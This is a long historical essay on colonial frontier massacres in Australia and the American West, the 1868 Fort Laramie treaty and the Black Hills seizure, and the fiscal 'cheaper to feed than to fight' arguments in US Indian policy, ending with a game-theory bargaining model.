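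The University of Newcastle's *Statistics* break down a slightly earlier version, with 426 massacres, by decade. The last column uses the state's present borders.

| Decade | Massacres in Australia | People killed | Massacres in New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820s | 45 | 638 | 13 |
| 1830s | 39 | 994 | 14 |
| 1840s | 87 | 2,200 | 25 |
| 1850s | 27 | 566 | 6 |
| 1860s | 40 | 1,028 | 2 |
| 1870s | 44 | 1,602 | 1 |
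| 1880s | 41 | 1,678 | 0 |
| 1890s | 52 | 1,297 | 1 |
| 1900s | 11 | 397 | 1 |
| 1910s | 17 | 274 | 0 |
| 1920s | 15 | 282 | 0 |

Any deterrent effect of the hangings is hard to see. The number of massacres more than doubled in the following decade, and Ryan (2023), in *The Australian Wars*, gives a higher figure for the 1840s, over 100. Recorded deaths in New South Wales did fall slightly, from 662 in the 1830s to 609 in the 1840s, but 300 of the 1830s deaths come from a single event, at Slaughterhouse Creek in 1838, which the researchers gave only one star.

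The figures do not show that the trials made things worse, either. Recorded massacres in what is now Victoria rose from 11 to 34 in the 1840s, but colonists were also driving sheep and cattle into new country at the time. In Tasmania, massacres fell from 29 in the 1820s to three in the 1830s because so few Aboriginal people were left. Measuring deterrence requires comparing similar frontiers with and without the threat of trial, which a list of massacres does not allow.

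The researchers also think that massacres became harder to detect after Myall Creek. If so, the later figures miss more killings than the earlier ones, and the real increase was larger than the recorded one. The database excludes killings of five or fewer people, so it would not show a shift to smaller, less visible attacks. The death tolls are also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024 the researchers added 17 sites but lowered the total by 600 deaths, mainly because they stopped trusting some very large estimates from weak sources.

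The University of Newcastle's *New evidence reveals Aboriginal massacres committed on extensive scale* (2022) reported that the attacks had intensified over the decades. The average death toll rose from 21 before 1860 to 27 afterward, but the number of massacres did not rise. Attackers had better rifles after 1860. Police, soldiers and other government agents, including Queensland's Native Police, took part in about half of all the massacres, so reporting those massacres to the government was unlikely to help.

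### Sand Creek

In September 1864, the Cheyenne chief Black Kettle and other leaders met Colorado's governor, John Evans, and Colonel John Chivington near Denver. The chiefs left believing they had made peace. They brought their people to Fort Lyon, in the southeast of the territory, and its commander told them to camp about forty miles away on Sand Creek. At dawn on November 29, Chivington attacked the camp with about 700 volunteer soldiers and four howitzers.

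About 500 people were at Sand Creek. Whitacre (2001), in *The Search for the Site of the Sand Creek Massacre*, puts the dead at 150 or more, mostly women, children and the elderly, while the National Park Service's *Sand Creek Massacre* puts them at over 230. The soldiers mutilated the bodies, and people in Denver welcomed them back as heroes.

Captain Silas Soule and Lieutenant Joseph Cramer, who had refused to fire at Sand Creek, described the massacre in letters to Major Edward Wynkoop, their former commander. The National Park Service's *Wayside* credits those letters with starting inquiries by two congressional committees and an army commission. All three condemned Chivington. But he had left the army in early January 1865, so, as the Sand Creek Massacre Foundation notes, the army could no longer charge him, and no civilian court did. In April, after Soule had testified, a soldier shot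 him dead in Denver. Evans lost the governorship that summer. By August The Spectator, a London weekly, was reporting the congressional investigators' findings.

In a treaty that October, the United States repudiated the "gross and wanton outrages" at Sand Creek and promised compensation. The National Park Service says many descendants of the victims have never received any. The scandal advanced the careers of reformers such as Samuel Tappan, who had chaired the army inquiry and became a member of the Peace Commission of 1867. In a report to Congress of more than 500 pages, another investigation, led by Senator James Doolittle, blamed most Indian hostility on "lawless white men".

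The scandal is difficult to separate from the war that the massacre caused. Cheyenne, Arapaho and Sioux warriors retaliated across the plains, and the Office of Indian Affairs reported in 1867 that the attack had driven the survivors to seek help from the Comanche and Apache. When senators debated the commission that July, they talked at length about the expense of fighting and the safety of the railroads. Reservations had already been federal policy for more than a decade. Oman himself lists several causes besides Sand Creek, including more recent fighting in which Sioux and their allies wiped out an army detachment and another army force burned a village.

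Not everyone on the commission shared Tappan's outlook. General William Tecumseh Sherman, another member, had written a month before Congress created the commission that "it makes little difference whether they be coaxed out by Indian commissioners or killed". The act that created the commission also let the Secretary of War raise up to 4,000 volunteers to move the tribes by force if the talks failed. In November 1868, after Black Kettle had agreed to another treaty, regular cavalry attacked his village on the Washita River. They killed him, his wife and more than 100 others. Wynkoop, by then the tribe's agent, resigned, but nobody stood trial for the attack.

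### Marias River

On January 23, 1870, Major Eugene Baker attacked a camp of Piegan Blackfeet on the Marias River in Montana while looking for a different band. In ICT's *Native History*, Walter Fleming, who headed Native American studies at Montana State University, says at least 173 people died, only 15 of them men of fighting age. Baker claimed to have beaten 120 warriors. His men also captured about 140 women and children, then found that many had smallpox and turned them loose in the winter cold without food or shelter.

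Baker's superiors edited his reports, and the War Department accepted them. William Pease, an army officer serving as the Blackfeet's agent, supplied contrary evidence. According to *Baker Massacre*, an unsigned local history, his report that most of the dead were women and children reached the reformer Vincent Colyer, and a member read it out in Congress. On March 3 a U.S. House resolution, *Piegan Indians*, asked the Secretary of War for the army's papers on the expedition. Sherman, who now commanded the army, wanted to know the exact number and sex of the dead. He still defended Baker, and the army never put Baker or his men on trial.

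At the time of the massacre, Congress was considering a plan to move Indian affairs from the Interior Department to the War Department. According to *Soldiers massacre the wrong camp of Indians*, the outrage stopped the plan. That July Congress also barred army officers from serving as Indian agents, and President Ulysses Grant turned to the churches to fill the posts. Exposure directly affected who would manage confined people, but it did not give the Piegan their land back or change many minds in Montana, where one journalist mocked Baker's critics as "namby-pamby, sniffling old maid sentimentalists".

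### Nineteen minutes in Tucson

In early 1871 Lieutenant Royal Whitman let nearly 500 Aravaipa and Pinal Apache settle near Camp Grant, an army post about fifty miles from Tucson, Arizona. He gave them rations, and they cut hay for the army and harvested barley for nearby ranchers. Some people in Tucson blamed them for every raid in the region. Before dawn on April 30, six Americans, 48 Mexican Americans and 92 Tohono O'odham, who were old enemies of the Apache, surrounded the camp. Most of the Apache men were away hunting. The attackers killed as many as 144 people, only eight of them men. They also carried off 29 children and sold nearly all of them into slavery in Mexico.

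Whitman buried the dead and told the survivors that his soldiers had taken no part. Officers' reports reached the eastern press and the Board of Indian Commissioners, a group of reformers who advised the government. The board's report prints a speech, evidently about this massacre, demanding that the government punish an outrage "on its good name and on its helpless prisoners". The leaders of the attack included well-known Tucson citizens, and several of the attackers later helped run the local pioneers' society, but the speaker blamed gamblers and murderers who had fled to Arizona from elsewhere.

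President Grant threatened to put Arizona under martial law unless it tried the killers. A grand jury then indicted 100 men. The trial in December dealt mainly with Apache raids, and the jury acquitted all the defendants after deliberating for 19 minutes.

Meanwhile the government sent Colyer, the board's secretary, to Arizona, where he marked out several reservations. Scandal led to confinement more directly here than in the other cases. But Whitman's Apache had not been protected by living where the army could watch and feed them. General George Crook then fought the Apache who stayed outside the new boundaries, and by April 1873 he had forced nearly all of them onto reservations. At a peace conference in 1872, the survivors of Camp Grant asked for their children back. Officials found six and kept them at the post under a governess.

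### Coniston and Caledon Bay

In August 1928 Aboriginal men killed Fred Brooks, a dingo trapper, on Coniston station in the Northern Territory, which the Australian federal government ran. Over the next two months Constable William Murray rode out with armed parties and shot Warlpiri, Anmatyerre and Kaytetye people at many camps. The official count was 31 dead, but most historians think at least twice that many were killed.

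Murray helped make the killings public. That November he testified in Darwin against two Warlpiri men accused of murdering Brooks, and said he had shot to kill. The jury acquitted both men. Missionaries protested, newspapers in the southern cities and in London reported the killings, and the federal government appointed a board of inquiry. One of its three members was the official who had sent Murray out. The board heard only one Aboriginal witness, a police tracker, and found every shooting justified. The Newcastle researchers could not locate all the killings, so they recorded each of Murray's three expeditions as a single massacre.

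Four years later, at Caledon Bay in Arnhem Land, on the territory's north coast, Yolngu men killed five Japanese fishermen. In 1933 a Yolngu man named Dhakiyarr speared Constable Albert McColl, who had come to investigate the killings and had detained one of Dhakiyarr's wives. Officials in Darwin proposed a punitive expedition and warned the government in Canberra to expect many Aboriginal casualties. The plan became public before anyone set out. Churches, trade unions, women's groups and anthropologists protested, many of them with Coniston in mind, and the government dropped the plan.

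The Church Missionary Society, an Anglican body, had offered to send its own men instead. They persuaded Dhakiyarr and three others to go to Darwin in 1934, where a judge sentenced Dhakiyarr to death and sentenced the other three to twenty years in prison for killing the fishermen. In *Tuckiar v The King*, the High Court of Australia overturned Dhakiyarr's conviction because his trial had been unfair. He disappeared on his release, and many people suspected that police had murdered him. The other three went home in 1936 after the anthropologist Donald Thomson pressed the government to free them.

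The protest over Caledon Bay almost certainly saved lives because it came before the proposed expedition. Conditions also favored the protesters. Arnhem Land had been an Aboriginal reserve since 1931, few whites wanted to live there, and the missionaries were ready to go. Nobody was punished after the Coniston massacre was exposed, but people remembered it when officials proposed to do much the same thing again.

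### When exposure mattered

A massacre usually became public only when someone inside the army or the administration reported it. Soule, Pease and Whitman could contradict the official account because they held official posts themselves. Holding a post was not enough in California, where Major Johnson was reprimanded for his warnings about Round Valley.

Reformers also needed an audience far from the frontier that could pressure the government. Local jurors quickly acquitted the Myall Creek defendants and the Camp Grant raiders. Plunkett could prosecute the Myall Creek killings again because he and Gipps answered to London, not to the squatters. Voters in the eastern United States had no economic interests on the Marias River or in Tucson. California's settlers, by contrast, had votes in Congress, and no comparable eastern movement was demanding that the government stop them.

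Exposing a massacre had the most effect when someone could offer the government another policy it was willing to adopt. The alternative was treaties and reservations after Sand Creek, civilian agents after Marias River, and a missionary party at Caledon Bay. Gipps had very little to offer in 1838. London was sending a few protectors to the district around Melbourne, but no boundary kept stockmen away from Aboriginal camps on the northern frontier, and Gipps had no troops to enforce one.

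The reformers' reading is largely right about US policy between 1865 and 1871, though the cost of war was pushing the government in the same direction. It is wrong about punishment, since no one went to prison for the three American massacres. The pessimistic reading fits Australia better until 1933. It may even be too mild, because the best-documented massacres are the ones whose perpetrators failed to keep them secret, and nobody knows how many others stayed secret.

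## Red Cloud's War and the treaty it won, 1866–1877

In the summer of 1868 the US Army abandoned three forts on the northern plains because the Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, and their Northern Cheyenne and Arapaho allies had made that their condition for peace. Reformers who had gained influence after Sand Creek helped write the treaty, but by then the forts were guarding a road that Lakota fighters had already made useless.

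The road was the Bozeman Trail, which ran through the Powder River country, east of the Bighorn Mountains, to the gold mines of Montana. The Lakota had taken most of this country from the Crow, and by 1866 it was the only good hunting ground they had left. The payments under the 1851 treaty ran out that year, and the Lakota had never agreed to the Senate's cut in them. In its January 1868 report, the Indian Peace Commission acknowledged that the Lakota therefore had some right to consider themselves no longer bound to let the government build roads.

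The army had first tried to secure the route with an expedition in 1865. *Red Cloud's War* (Brown, 2016) quotes an order from the expedition's commander, General Patrick Connor, to accept no surrender and kill every male Indian over twelve. Connor's superior, General John Pope, called the order "atrocious" and worried that it would disgrace the government. The expedition achieved little apart from building Fort Reno, the first of the three forts.

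In June 1866 the Interior Department invited the Lakota to Fort Laramie to negotiate for the road. While they were talking, Colonel Henry Carrington arrived with about 700 soldiers and orders to build more forts along the road. Red Cloud, a war leader of the Oglala Lakota, walked out. The government signed a treaty with bands that mostly lived elsewhere. President Andrew Johnson did not mention the Indians of the northern plains in his annual message to Congress that December.

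### The Fetterman fight

Carrington built Fort Phil Kearny and Fort C. F. Smith that summer. With Fort Reno, he had three posts to protect a route of about 500 miles. Lakota and Cheyenne parties attacked travelers, woodcutters and supply trains almost continually. On December 21, 1866, a few riders lured Captain William Fetterman and 80 men away from Fort Phil Kearny into an ambush that killed all 81.

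A week later General Sherman, who commanded the army on the plains, telegraphed General Ulysses Grant, who headed the entire army. Sherman wanted to act "with vindictive earnestness against the Sioux, even to their extermination, men, women and children." *Letter of the Secretary of War*, a collection of papers that Edwin Stanton sent to the Senate, includes this telegram and another that Sherman sent the next day. In the second, Sherman was trying to find out whether two new regiments of Black soldiers would be ready by April, and he noted that the Sioux reportedly had 3,000 well-armed warriors in country where it was very hard to operate.

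Brown doubts that Sherman meant the first telegram literally, and thinks he wrote it in anger and probably for the public. But two days later Sherman wrote much the same thing privately to his brother. In *Lieutenant-General William T. Sherman to Senator John Sherman, December 30, 1866*, he supposed that the Sioux and Cheyenne were now so hemmed in that they must be exterminated, though this reads more like a prediction than a plan.

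The army tried to take revenge. According to an 1867 army report reproduced by RootsWeb, troops had instructions to pursue the Sioux in midwinter if they could, but soon found that nobody could survive in the open. In spring, the government sent commissioners to investigate. In the report, the army complained that nearly a year had passed without vengeance and that it was now too late. Nothing in the report suggests that the officers had changed their minds about what the Sioux deserved.

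### Why the government gave up the road

The army shrank from about a million men at the end of the Civil War to fewer than 60,000 by 1867. About a third of those were occupying the South, where Congress was trying to rebuild state governments and protect freed slaves. That August the general commanding on the Platte told a New York newspaper that he would need at least 20,000 men for a general war on the plains, and perhaps as many again from a neighboring command.

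The government also had a more important route to protect. The Union Pacific was building the eastern half of the first transcontinental railroad through Nebraska and what is now Wyoming. In January 1867 the company's vice president warned Grant that construction might stop unless the army gave it more protection. The army's main campaign that spring was farther south, to guard the railroads, while the garrisons on the Bozeman Trail mostly defended themselves.

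They did this fairly well. In August 1867 hundreds of warriors attacked a party cutting hay near Fort C. F. Smith and another cutting wood near Fort Phil Kearny. The soldiers had new breech-loading rifles, which they could fire much faster than their old muskets, and they held out both times. Red Cloud's forces could not capture the forts. But almost no civilians used the trail that year, so the soldiers were protecting little besides the forts. Days after the August attacks, Indians attacked a freight train in Nebraska, which alarmed the government more because it wanted the railroad far more than the trail.

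The railroad's advance also made the army's three forts easier to give up, because travelers could ride farther west by train and then take a wagon road to Montana on the other side of the Bighorns. The Lakota told the Peace Commission that they did not object to such a road. In March 1868 Grant ordered the army to give up the forts and get "all the capital with the Indians that can be made out of the change." He wanted to move early because new attacks might make it impossible to leave, presumably by making the army seem to be running away.

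Brown concludes that the United States was giving up territory to gain time in a longer war that it expected to win. Brown is right that the United States was conceding little by 1868, but the road had lost its value partly because Red Cloud had closed it. When Carrington's soldiers came under siege, the railroad did not yet extend far enough to replace the road, and an unopposed army would have had no reason to leave.

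### The terms of 1868

Red Cloud refused to meet the commissioners until the soldiers left. The commissioners signed the treaty on April 29, 1868, with leaders of the Brulé, a Lakota people who had mostly stayed out of the war, and then collected signatures from other bands. The last troops left that summer, and the Lakota and their allies burned two of the forts. Red Cloud signed at Fort Laramie in early November, after the fall hunt.

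Oklahoma State University's *Treaty with the Sioux* sets out two kinds of territory. The first was the Great Sioux Reservation, which covered nearly all of what is now South Dakota west of the Missouri River, including the Black Hills. The United States promised the Sioux "absolute and undisturbed use" of it. The second, "unceded Indian territory," lay farther west, between the North Platte River and the Bighorns. No white person could settle there, or even pass through without the Indians' consent. The government also promised to close the road to Montana.

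The Sioux could hunt on land north of the North Platte and along the Republican River, but only while there were enough buffalo "to justify the chase." In return they gave up any right to live permanently outside the reservation and promised not to oppose the railroads. The government would supply clothing for thirty years. For four years, anyone who settled on the reservation and could not find enough food would get a pound of meat and a pound of flour a day. The Sioux also promised to send their children to school.

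The treaty's strongest protection against later pressure was its rule that no cession of any part of the reservation would be valid unless at least three-fourths of the adult men signed it. The government therefore could not lawfully take land by bribing a few chiefs, as it had done with the Creeks in Georgia.

The Sioux gave up an enormous area in the 1868 treaty. The Indian Claims Commission valued that land at $45,685,000, according to a court opinion on Midpage. An early historian, quoted in the Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw, was therefore wrong to describe the treaty as "conceding everything demanded by the enemy and exacting nothing in return."

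### What fighting had won

Other treaties the commissioners made around the same time show which terms the Lakota probably owed to their strength. In October 1867, the commissioners met the Kiowa, Comanche, Southern Cheyenne and other southern tribes at Medicine Lodge Creek in Kansas. As Oman describes, those tribes also got reservations, thirty years of goods, hunting rights outside the boundary and the three-fourths rule, though none of them had forced the army to give up a fort. The Crow, who were friendly to the United States, got the same daily ration as the Lakota in a treaty of May 1868.

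The commissioners wanted the reservation in any case. A month before the Fetterman fight, Sherman had proposed keeping the Sioux north of the Platte to leave a wide belt of country clear for the railroads. He wanted to "deal summarily" with anyone found outside the lines without a pass. Congress's plans in 1867 also included a reservation north of Nebraska and west of the Missouri. The commission's report said that gathering the tribes in such districts was the only alternative to extermination. The commission also wanted to replace their languages with English.

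The Lakota therefore seem to have won the closing of the road, the abandonment of the forts and a territory that whites could not enter. These were substantial gains, and the army had publicly refused the first two in 1866. But they lay mostly outside the reservation, in country where the Lakota could hunt but had agreed not to settle permanently.

Some commissioners were already trying to take back part of what they had signed. In October 1868, a month before Red Cloud came in, the commission met in Chicago. Sherman had arranged for another general to attend to give the military members a majority. The commission recommended that the government stop Indians from hunting outside their reservations, force those who refused to move, and make no more treaties with tribes as nations.

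Sherman had also helped make a very different treaty that June, with the Navajo. In 1864 the army had defeated them and marched about 8,000 to Bosque Redondo, a barren tract in eastern New Mexico, where hunger and disease killed many. The Navajo had no army left, but when they asked to go home, Sherman and Samuel Tappan agreed to let them return to part of their old country. The farming experiment at Bosque Redondo had failed, and few whites wanted the Navajo's land. The Navajo still live on that land, now the largest reservation in the United States. Their case suggests that a people did not need military strength to get land back.

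### Gold in the Black Hills

In 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led an army expedition into the Black Hills and reported gold. The treaty required the army to keep miners out, and General Philip Sheridan ordered his officers to use force if necessary. He also said he would give "cordial support" to settling the hills if Congress first ended the Sioux's rights there. Newspapers in the region printed both statements, so prospectors could see that the army expected to let them in eventually.

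The government first tried to buy the land. In September 1875 its commissioners met the Lakota at a council that History Nebraska (2023) ranks among the largest such gatherings in American history. The commissioners offered $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year to rent them. Lakota leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million, and the talks failed.

In November, President Grant met Sheridan and two cabinet members and decided that the army would stop resisting the miners, because he thought resistance only made them more eager. Sheridan wrote that officers should do this quietly and keep the president's decision confidential. As in Knox's time, the government could keep its promise only by using soldiers against its own citizens, and it was no longer willing to do so.

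On December 6, 1875, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs ordered all Lakota hunting in the unceded territory to come to the agencies by January 31 or be treated as hostile. The treaty allowed them to hunt there, and winter made the deadline impossible to meet. Many historians think the order's real purpose was to break the bands that opposed selling the Black Hills. Officials expected an easy war. An official quoted in littlebighorn.info's *Forty-Fourth Congress, First Session* had estimated that there were a few hundred hostile Sioux and advised attacking them in winter with about 1,000 soldiers.

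That was a bad underestimate. On June 25, 1876, Lakota and Cheyenne fighters killed Custer and about 260 other men at the Little Bighorn River in Montana. It was a much bigger victory than the one over Fetterman, but this time the government offered no concessions. It sent more troops, kept them in the field through the winter, and took guns and horses even from Lakota who had stayed at the agencies.

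### Sign or go hungry

The Lakota could still defeat the army in battle in 1876, but many of them now depended on the government for food. The treaty had guaranteed rations for only four years, and after that period ended in 1872, Congress kept paying for food without a legal obligation to do so. On August 15, 1876, it voted to stop paying unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills and their hunting rights outside the reservation.

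A new commission took a finished agreement to the agencies that autumn. Its members included Henry Whipple, an Episcopal bishop who had long campaigned for fairer treatment of Indians. The commissioners told the Sioux that the government no longer had to feed them. They also sought the Sioux's consent to removal to Indian Territory, in what is now Oklahoma, according to an Indian Office report in the University of Utah collection. The commissioners presented the agreement only to chiefs and leading men, and about 10 percent of adult men signed, not the 75 percent the treaty required. Congress made the agreement law anyway in February 1877.

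The United States took more than seven million acres, including the Black Hills, and promised rations until the Sioux could support themselves. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus interest from 1877, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

The three-fourths rule still had some force. When the government wanted more of the reservation in 1888, it sent commissioners to collect the required signatures. Only 22 men signed at Standing Rock, the first agency they visited, and 120 of 282 signed at Crow Creek, according to another report in the University of Utah collection. The attempt failed, but a second commission succeeded the next year with better terms and heavy pressure, and the Sioux lost about nine million more acres. The rule had delayed a cession that officials were willing to postpone,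 though they had ignored it in 1876 to get the gold.

### What strength bought

Lakota strength probably saved lives in the late 1860s. The cavalry killed Black Kettle while he was camped on the Washita River, even though he had signed a treaty, but the army stayed out of the Powder River country for years. Strength does not explain why the Lakota survived after 1877, when they no longer had the horses or guns to fight. Once the government had the Black Hills, it could have let them starve, but it fed them, often badly, and spent at least $43 million on their rations over the following decades. They kept the unceded territory they had won for only about eight years, though, until miners wanted the country next to it and the government adopted the Peace Commission's idea of ending hunting outside the reservations.

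The Māori of New Zealand held out longer, with a weaker treaty. In the Treaty of Waitangi, which they and British officials first signed in February 1840, Britain guaranteed their possession of their land. The English and Māori versions differed on how much authority the chiefs had given up. By 1858 there were about as many settlers as Māori, and the colony wanted more land than Māori would sell. In 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, the home of a movement that had chosen a Māori king partly to stop land sales. Māori built earthworks that were dangerous to attack, and it took thousands of soldiers to defeat them. The colonial government then confiscated about 1.2 million acres in the district, but the British government was tiring of the expense and withdrew its last regiment in 1870.

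The king, Tāwhiao, retreated south with his followers into hill country that settlers called the King Country. Māori there closed the boundary to Europeans, and when they killed a farm worker who had crossed it in 1873, the government chose not to invade. It waited until the mid-1880s, when local leaders agreed to let a railway through in return for promises about their land and authority. By then settlers outnumbered Māori about ten to one. The government broke some of those promises and bought much of the district over the next few decades. The unwritten boundary had kept settlers out for about twenty years, more than twice as long as the Fort Laramie treaty protected the Black Hills, but the King Country had no gold rush to draw settlers in.

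## "Cheaper to feed than to fight": the cost of Indian wars

In its report of January 1868, the Indian Peace Commission rejected calls to exterminate the tribes of the Great Plains as inhumane. It added that extermination would be very hard to carry out and that "it costs less to civilize than to kill." Henry Knox had made a similar comparison between the costs of war and peace in 1789. By 1868 officials had several recent wars to draw on, and over the next few years they turned the comparison into a slogan.

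### A million dollars apiece

The commissioners' main example was the war with the Cheyenne and their allies after the Sand Creek massacre, which they said had cost the government $30 million. In the spring and summer of 1865 the army took 8,000 soldiers away from the Civil War to fight it. Hundreds of soldiers died. The commissioners calculated that the year's campaign killed 15 or 20 Indians, at more than a million dollars each. The fighting of 1867 achieved even less. General Winfield Hancock burned a Cheyenne and Sioux village in Kansas that April, and the tribes retaliated against settlers, soldiers and supply trains. The commissioners believed the tribes had lost six men since the village was burned.

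The cost per death depends on whether the count includes the 150 or more people soldiers killed at Sand Creek. The commissioners left them out. Including them would bring the figure below $200,000, but most of them were not fighters, and killing them had started the expensive part of the war.

The best figures on the cost of feeding come from *The Indian Question* (1874) by Francis Walker, a former Commissioner of Indian Affairs. He wrote that the government was feeding 20,000 Sioux for $1.5 million a year, which is $75 a person, or about 20 cents a day. Walker thought the tribe that the army fought in 1864 and 1865 had numbered perhaps 4,000 people. Feeding them at the Sioux rate would have cost $300,000 a year, so the $30 million spent on the war would have fed them for a century. Other tribes joined the war, but even if it involved 20,000 people, the money would have fed them all for twenty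 years.

This comparison somewhat overstates the savings from feeding. Rations did not replace the army, which still kept troops beside the Sioux agencies, and they could prevent war only if they arrived. The commissioners admitted that agents had pocketed the money and driven Indians to starvation, and they reported a belief that such theft had caused the Sioux war in Minnesota in 1862.

### Who did the sums

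Nathaniel Taylor, the commission's president, also ran the Indian Office. Civilians in the Interior Department had managed Indian affairs since 1849, and the army wanted the job back. The commissioners reasoned that the War Department should have it if the country meant to fight the tribes, and that civilians should keep it if the country wanted peace. A higher estimate of the cost of war therefore strengthened the case for leaving Indian affairs with Taylor's office.

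Taylor raised his figures during the year. In his 1868 annual report as Commissioner of Indian Affairs, he put the cost of the same Cheyenne war at "probably not less than" $40 million. He wrote that the war of 1867 had cost several million dollars and that more than 300 soldiers and citizens had died in it, while only six Indians were killed. The Powder River war had cost many millions of dollars and killed several hundred people. The army had also spent many millions on four campaigns against the Navajo, three of which failed. Taylor used these examples to argue that soldiers started the wars and should not take charge of the peace.

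General Sherman and three other regular army generals signed the January report, with its figures of $30 million and a million dollars apiece, so the cost argument was more than an office defending its budget. When the commission met again that October, with a military majority, it recommended giving Indian affairs to the War Department. The generals had accepted that Indian wars were ruinously expensive but still reached the opposite conclusion about who should manage the tribes.

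In the report for 1874, Edward Smith, by then Commissioner of Indian Affairs, wrote that it was "cheaper to feed than to fight wild Indians." Smith claimed that six years of rations had made the Sioux unwilling to fight. The more warlike bands could not persuade their relatives at the agencies to give up coffee, sugar and beef for the dangers of a campaign, and Custer had just marched into the Black Hills without meeting resistance. On this account, rations did more than postpone a war, because people who depended on the government for food could less easily start one. Despite his interest in saving money, Smith wanted the government to punish every raid "at any cost."

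A year later Smith, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, wrote that the money spent on fighting a small part of the Sioux in 1862 would support the whole people forever if invested at 7 percent. He did not give the sum, but based on Walker's figures, it would take about $21.4 million to yield the $1.5 million a year that the rations cost. Smith also thought that a Sioux war a few years earlier would have cost at least $50 million. At 7 percent, that would have yielded $3.5 million a year, more than twice the cost of the rations.

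The same arithmetic could justify killing the Sioux if the army could have done it for less than $21 million, since that would have been cheaper than feeding them forever. After a cheap victory that left them alive, the government would still have had to pay for rations, but it could have decided how much to spend.

### Walker's waiting game

By 1874 Walker no longer had an office to defend, and he called the payments "blackmail". He described how northern Sioux had robbed and murdered a rancher named Powell near Fort Laramie in 1872. Officials demanded the killers at two councils and did not get them, but they still sent no troops and continued the rations.

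Walker thought they were right. He wrote that a man who climbs a tree to escape a bear does not lose his honor, and that with "wild men" too the only question was whether it was easiest and safest to fight, coax or run. Spending on Indian affairs had risen from about $4 million a year in 1866–1868 to $7 million, so Walker estimated the cost of peace at about $3 million a year. (His own table shows an average increase nearer $2.2 million from 1869 to 1872.) He compared this with the cost of five wars since 1852, which together came to well over $100 million, although each had aimed only to make one tribe give way on one point.

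His estimate for a general war is harder to believe. He thought it would cost nearly as much as the most expensive year of the Civil War, when the War Department spent about $1 billion, even though by his own count the opposing tribes could field about 8,000 warriors.

Walker was more convincing about the settlers. After the transcontinental railroad opened, they had spread up valleys and streams all over the West instead of living behind a single frontier. A general war would have killed many of them before anyone could warn them. Walker also thought reservations made war cheaper. The army was too small to take on whole tribes, but it could attack the bands that stayed outside the reservations while the government fed their relatives inside.

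This was to last only until railroads and settlement had surrounded the tribes. Rations put off war in the meantime, and the delay favored the government. Walker predicted that an agent would soon be showing a proud chief which row of potatoes to hoe before dinner. He wrote that if the Sioux and Comanche understood what the next few years would bring, they would go to war at once.

Walker's financial argument covered only tribes that could still do damage. He did not propose to abandon them once they were harmless. He wanted permanent reservations, closed to whites, where the government would teach people to support themselves, but he justified this by duty and by what he thought was good for both races.

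### Canada does the same sum

Canada bought its own plains in the 1870s and had far less money for a war. Historians often repeat that the United States was spending about $20 million a year on Indian wars when Canada's whole national budget was about $19 million. The American figure is rough, but Canada plainly could not have afforded wars on that scale. In 1877 Prime Minister Alexander Mackenzie's government admitted that its treaties were expensive, but defended them as the cheapest policy in the end, and as a humane and Christian one. It pointed to the Sioux war just across the border.

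The terms were not generous. In Treaties 1 and 2, of 1871, the Swampy Cree and Chippewa gave up 52,400 square miles, according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains. In return they received reserves, schools, farm tools, and $3 a person at once and every year after. Ottawa also had reason to fear what would happen without treaties, since Cree parties stopped a telegraph crew and government surveyors in 1875. Few settlers had reached most of this land, so Canadian officials could negotiate before they faced armed voters like those who had made treaties hard to keep in Georgia and California.

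### Raid or trade

In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994) turned this kind of reasoning into a general model. In the model, as summarized by the International Center for Law & Economics, settlers and a tribe claim the same land, and each side decides whether to press its claim or drop it. If both press, they must either strike a bargain or fight.

Fighting destroys lives and property, so a bargain can leave both sides better off. Neither side will accept less in a deal than it expects to get from a war. If both expect the same result and can negotiate easily, they should never fight. Wars happen when one side overestimates its chances or when bargaining is difficult. Bargaining was difficult on the plains, where tribes moved with the bison, boundaries were unclear and chiefs often could not make their young men keep an agreement.

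The most original part of the argument is that a standing army weakened settlers' reason to negotiate by moving the cost of war to taxpayers elsewhere. Settlers who had to fight for land themselves, or in a local militia, bore much of that cost. The American Conservative adds that a standing army created officers whose careers and budgets depended on war, and quotes Sherman wondering in 1866 how "we can make a decent excuse for an Indian war." The quotation is weak evidence, because Sherman was traveling the plains without an escort that year and may only have meant that he saw no reason for a war.

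Anderson and McChesney tested the model by counting treaties and battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney's summary of the results. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles soared while treaties stopped. Anderson and McChesney also stress how much land the government bought. The Independent Institute, which draws on their article, puts the total paid for Indian land by the twentieth century at about $800 million.

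The counts fit the model, but they also fit other explanations. Treaties stopped partly because Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, after the House of Representatives grew tired of paying for treaties that only the Senate had approved. The government kept making agreements with tribes under other names. The frontier also reached the mounted tribes of the plains in the same decades in which the army grew, so we cannot tell from the counts which change mattered more.

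The contrast between armies and militias is even weaker. Federal soldiers fought the Seminole at enormous expense in the 1830s, when treaties still outnumbered battles. California's volunteers also fought at public expense. The Peace Commission wanted to bar governors from raising troops against Indians because Colorado's short-term volunteers had committed the Sand Creek massacre and cost the federal treasury millions. Anderson and McChesney are probably right that people fight more readily at someone else's expense, but settlers could do that without a standing army.

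Kades draws heavily on their model but rejects its sharp line between raiding and trading. Officials had many methods between the two, including threats, debt and bribery. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020), which also applies game theory, treats settlers' actions before a sale as a deliberate way to undermine the tribe's consent. The agreement that took the Black Hills, which some Sioux signed under threat of hunger, fell between a raid and a free trade.

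### What cheap war does to a price

Kades illustrates the bargaining with a small game. Peace is worth ten points, which the two sides divide. Each side can bargain hard or give way, and if both bargain hard, they go to war and the United States wins. The first number in each box is the American share.

| | Tribe bargains hard | Tribe gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **United States bargains hard** | 2 and 0 (war) | 9 and 1 |
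| **United States gives way** | 3 and 7 | 5 and 5 |

War destroys eight of the ten points and leaves the other two to the Americans. If either side is sure the other will fight, it does better to give way, which gets the tribe one point instead of none and the Americans three instead of two. A tribe with a reputation for fighting can therefore get good terms from a stronger enemy.

Now suppose war becomes cheap for the people who decide on it, either because taxpayers elsewhere pay or because the tribe has grown weak, so that fighting leaves the Americans with six points instead of two. They then do better to bargain hard whatever the tribe does. The tribe can see this, so it gives way and takes one point. Cheaper war may therefore lead to worse treaties for the tribe rather than more battles.

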